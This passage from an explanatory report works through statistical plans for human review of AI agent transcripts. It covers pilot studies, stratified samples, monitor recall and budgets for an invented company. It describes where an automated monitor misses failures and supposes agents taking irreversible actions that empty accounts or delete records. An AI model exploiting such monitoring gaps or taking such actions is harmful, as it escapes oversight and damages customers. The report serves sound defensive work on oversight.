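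*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) reports that two-stage plans of this kind did badly even when errors were far more common. In a simulation of five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%, the two-stage estimate after a small pilot had 4 to 38 times the squared error of an ideal allocation, while an equal split never had more than 1.5 times. On real online comments, the two-stage plan's ratio rose from 1.3 with 100 labels to 15.7 with 2,000, probably because a group that showed no errors in the pilot got no further labels while the ideal plan kept improving.

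Yamin's rule accounts for the range of variances that are still plausible after the pilot. For two groups, it takes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and puts the midpoint of each interval into Neyman's formula. Suppose the pilot finds one failure in support and none in the other groups. A rough version of the rule, using midpoints for all three groups, would divide the remaining 901 reviews into 526 for coding, 263 for purchasing and 112 for support. This is close to the groups' shares of traffic, which is sensible when the pilot gave so little information.

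Morikawa and colleagues instead assign reviews one at a time. Their program draws a plausible variance for each group, from a wider range for groups it knows little about, and picks the group where another review would help most if those variances were correct. It stayed within about 15% of the ideal in their simulations and about 8% on the comments. They did not test it on reviews that arrive in batches, and they advise a minimum number of reviews for every group in real use.

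The gains from a good second stage are often small. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) finds that reallocation has little advantage over an equal split when the amount of variation within each group is similar. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulated reviews of medical charts to check software that identifies patients with a disease. Compared with simple random sampling, a pilot followed by targeted reviews cut the typical error by about 4% when the risk score was a strong guide and by almost nothing when the score was useless. The best reason to run a pilot after a traffic shift is therefore to learn what the new sessions are like, and better precision is a secondary benefit.

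A two-stage plan can also bias the estimated failure rate. If reviewers stop reading a group whenever its pilot contains no failures, groups that had none by chance keep an estimate of zero, while further reading tends to lower pilot rates that were too high by chance. The overall estimate is then too low on average. The team can avoid this by making a separate estimate from each stage and averaging the two with weights it chose before the pilot. This method requires a minimum number of reviews for every group in both stages.

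### A plan for the invented company

This plan for the first week after the shift uses all 1,000 reviews. It assumes that the verdicts are correct and that the flagged queue is in no particular order.

| Part of the plan | Reviews | Failures found, recall 70% | Failures found, recall 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability sample, flagged | 80 | 20.2 | 8.6 |
| Probability sample, unflagged | 420 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
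| Extra customer support, at random | 150 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Flagged queue | 250 | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| Second readings | 100 | none new | none new |
| Total | 1,000 | about 89 | about 42 |

The main estimate of the failure rate comes from the 500 transcripts in the probability sample. Each flagged transcript counts as 250 sessions and each unflagged one as about 2,333. At 70% recall, the standard error is 0.24 points, slightly lower than the 0.27 points from 1,000 random reviews. Reviewers also find 12 times as many failures as they would with random reviews. At 30% recall, they still find six times as many, but the standard error rises to 0.35 points, about the same as from 590 random reviews.

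The 150 extra support reviews can reduce that loss if the computer draws them at random from all support sessions. The team can then combine them with the support transcripts in the main sample and weight the result by support's share of traffic. At 30% recall, with few support sessions flagged, this lowers the standard error to about 0.26 points. The team leaves reviews from the flagged queue out of the estimate.

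From the 150 reviews alone, the company could estimate the failure rate in customer support to within about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. If four of the transcripts are failures, the exact confidence interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. The company would know that support fails more often than its old traffic did, but not whether a repair had helped. Four weeks of these reviews would narrow the margin to about 1.4 points.

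These reviews also test the monitor where it is most likely to be weak. The team can check whether the monitor flagged each failed support session. If its recall in support were 70%, the chance that it missed all four failures would be 0.3⁴, or under 1%. Detecting low recall from the main sample would take much longer. In a typical week, that sample would contain one unflagged failure if recall were 70% and two if it were 30%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

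The second readings, 100 in total, cover every transcript marked as a failure in the random parts of the plan and a random selection of the cleared ones.

After the first week, the company can change the proportions. If the monitor misses most support failures, the company could move the 250 queue reviews to unflagged transcripts in the main sample. At 30% recall, this would lower the standard error from 0.35 to 0.28 points, even without the extra support reviews, but reviewers would find about 26 fewer failures. Adjusting only the split between flagged and unflagged transcripts within the 500 would lower the standard error to 0.34 points at best.

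*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes a way to update the chances of selection in later weeks. The team groups cases into risk tiers and measures how far the automated score has differed from human verdicts in each tier. It then sets each tier's chance of selection in proportion to its typical error, as in active inference, but never below a minimum. Customer support should have its own tiers at first.

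### If one failure could be catastrophic

The plan gives all failures equal weight. If some failures could empty a customer's account or delete a hospital's records, the team should first use the logs, rather than the monitor's scores, to list the sessions in which the agent had the power to do so.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested how much considering harm helps when choosing which of 70 airline customer-service tests to run again. A failure counted 5 if the task involved an irreversible action, 4 for a change with a payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change and 1 for a lookup. They replayed 824 recorded runs and compared how much weighted failure each method found in 50 runs, as a share of the maximum possible.

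| How the next test was chosen | Share of the maximum found |
| --- | --- |
| Each test in turn | 25% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66% |
| Highest failure rate times harm | 82% |
| Harm times a failure probability that allows for uncertainty | 86% |

Simply multiplying the failure rate by the harm performed almost as well as the best method. The study is only a rough guide to live traffic, because at least a quarter of the recorded runs failed and a company can't rerun a customer's session to see whether it fails again. The methods also search for failures without estimating their rate.

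If the dangerous sessions are few, people should read all of them. Suppose 200 sessions a week at the invented company include a purchase above $10,000. The company could make room for them by reading 200 fewer sessions from the flagged queue, without changing the probability sample. At 70% recall, and assuming that large purchases fail as often as others, the reviewers would find about 40 failures a week instead of 89, but they would check every purchase that could do serious damage. Each of the 200 sessions has an inclusion probability of 1, so the team can treat them as a separate stratum and count each once in the overall estimate.

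Reading transcripts afterward is a weak safeguard when too many sessions could cause a catastrophe for reviewers to read them all. Suppose 5,000 sessions a week could cause one and a single session does. Reviewers who read 500 at random have a 10% chance of seeing it. If they find no failures, there could still have been as many as 28 that week, at 95% confidence. Even a reviewer who finds the failure may be too late to reverse it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on what a reviewer can still do about an error, as well as on its probability, its impact and the cost of review. A person should therefore approve an irreversible action before the agent takes it, and the company should set aside staff time for these approvals before dividing the remaining time.

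### When the budget is too small to divide

If the company could read only 100 transcripts a week and kept the same proportions, the probability sample would have 50 transcripts. At 70% recall, the standard error would be 0.77 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate. The 15 extra support reviews would contain no failures in 63% of weeks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unflagged failure, reviewers would need to read about 1,360 unflagged transcripts, which would take 32 weeks at 42 a week.

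*FailureScope* (2026) found a similar limit when dividing tests of a language model among 25 groups. With 25 tests, an equal split gave each group one test, but the method needed at least three per group to estimate a failure rate reliably.

A team this small should answer one question at a time. Just after the shift, it could use all 100 reviews on random support transcripts, with a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. It could then read random transcripts from all traffic for ten weeks and pool the results, for a standard error of about 0.27 points if the traffic stayed the same. Meanwhile, it would have to rely on complaints and automated checks to find failures to fix.

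The company could also slow the shift down. If it opened customer support to a tenth of its customers at first, there would be about 300 support failures a week instead of 3,000, and 100 random reviews would measure the failure rate just as precisely.
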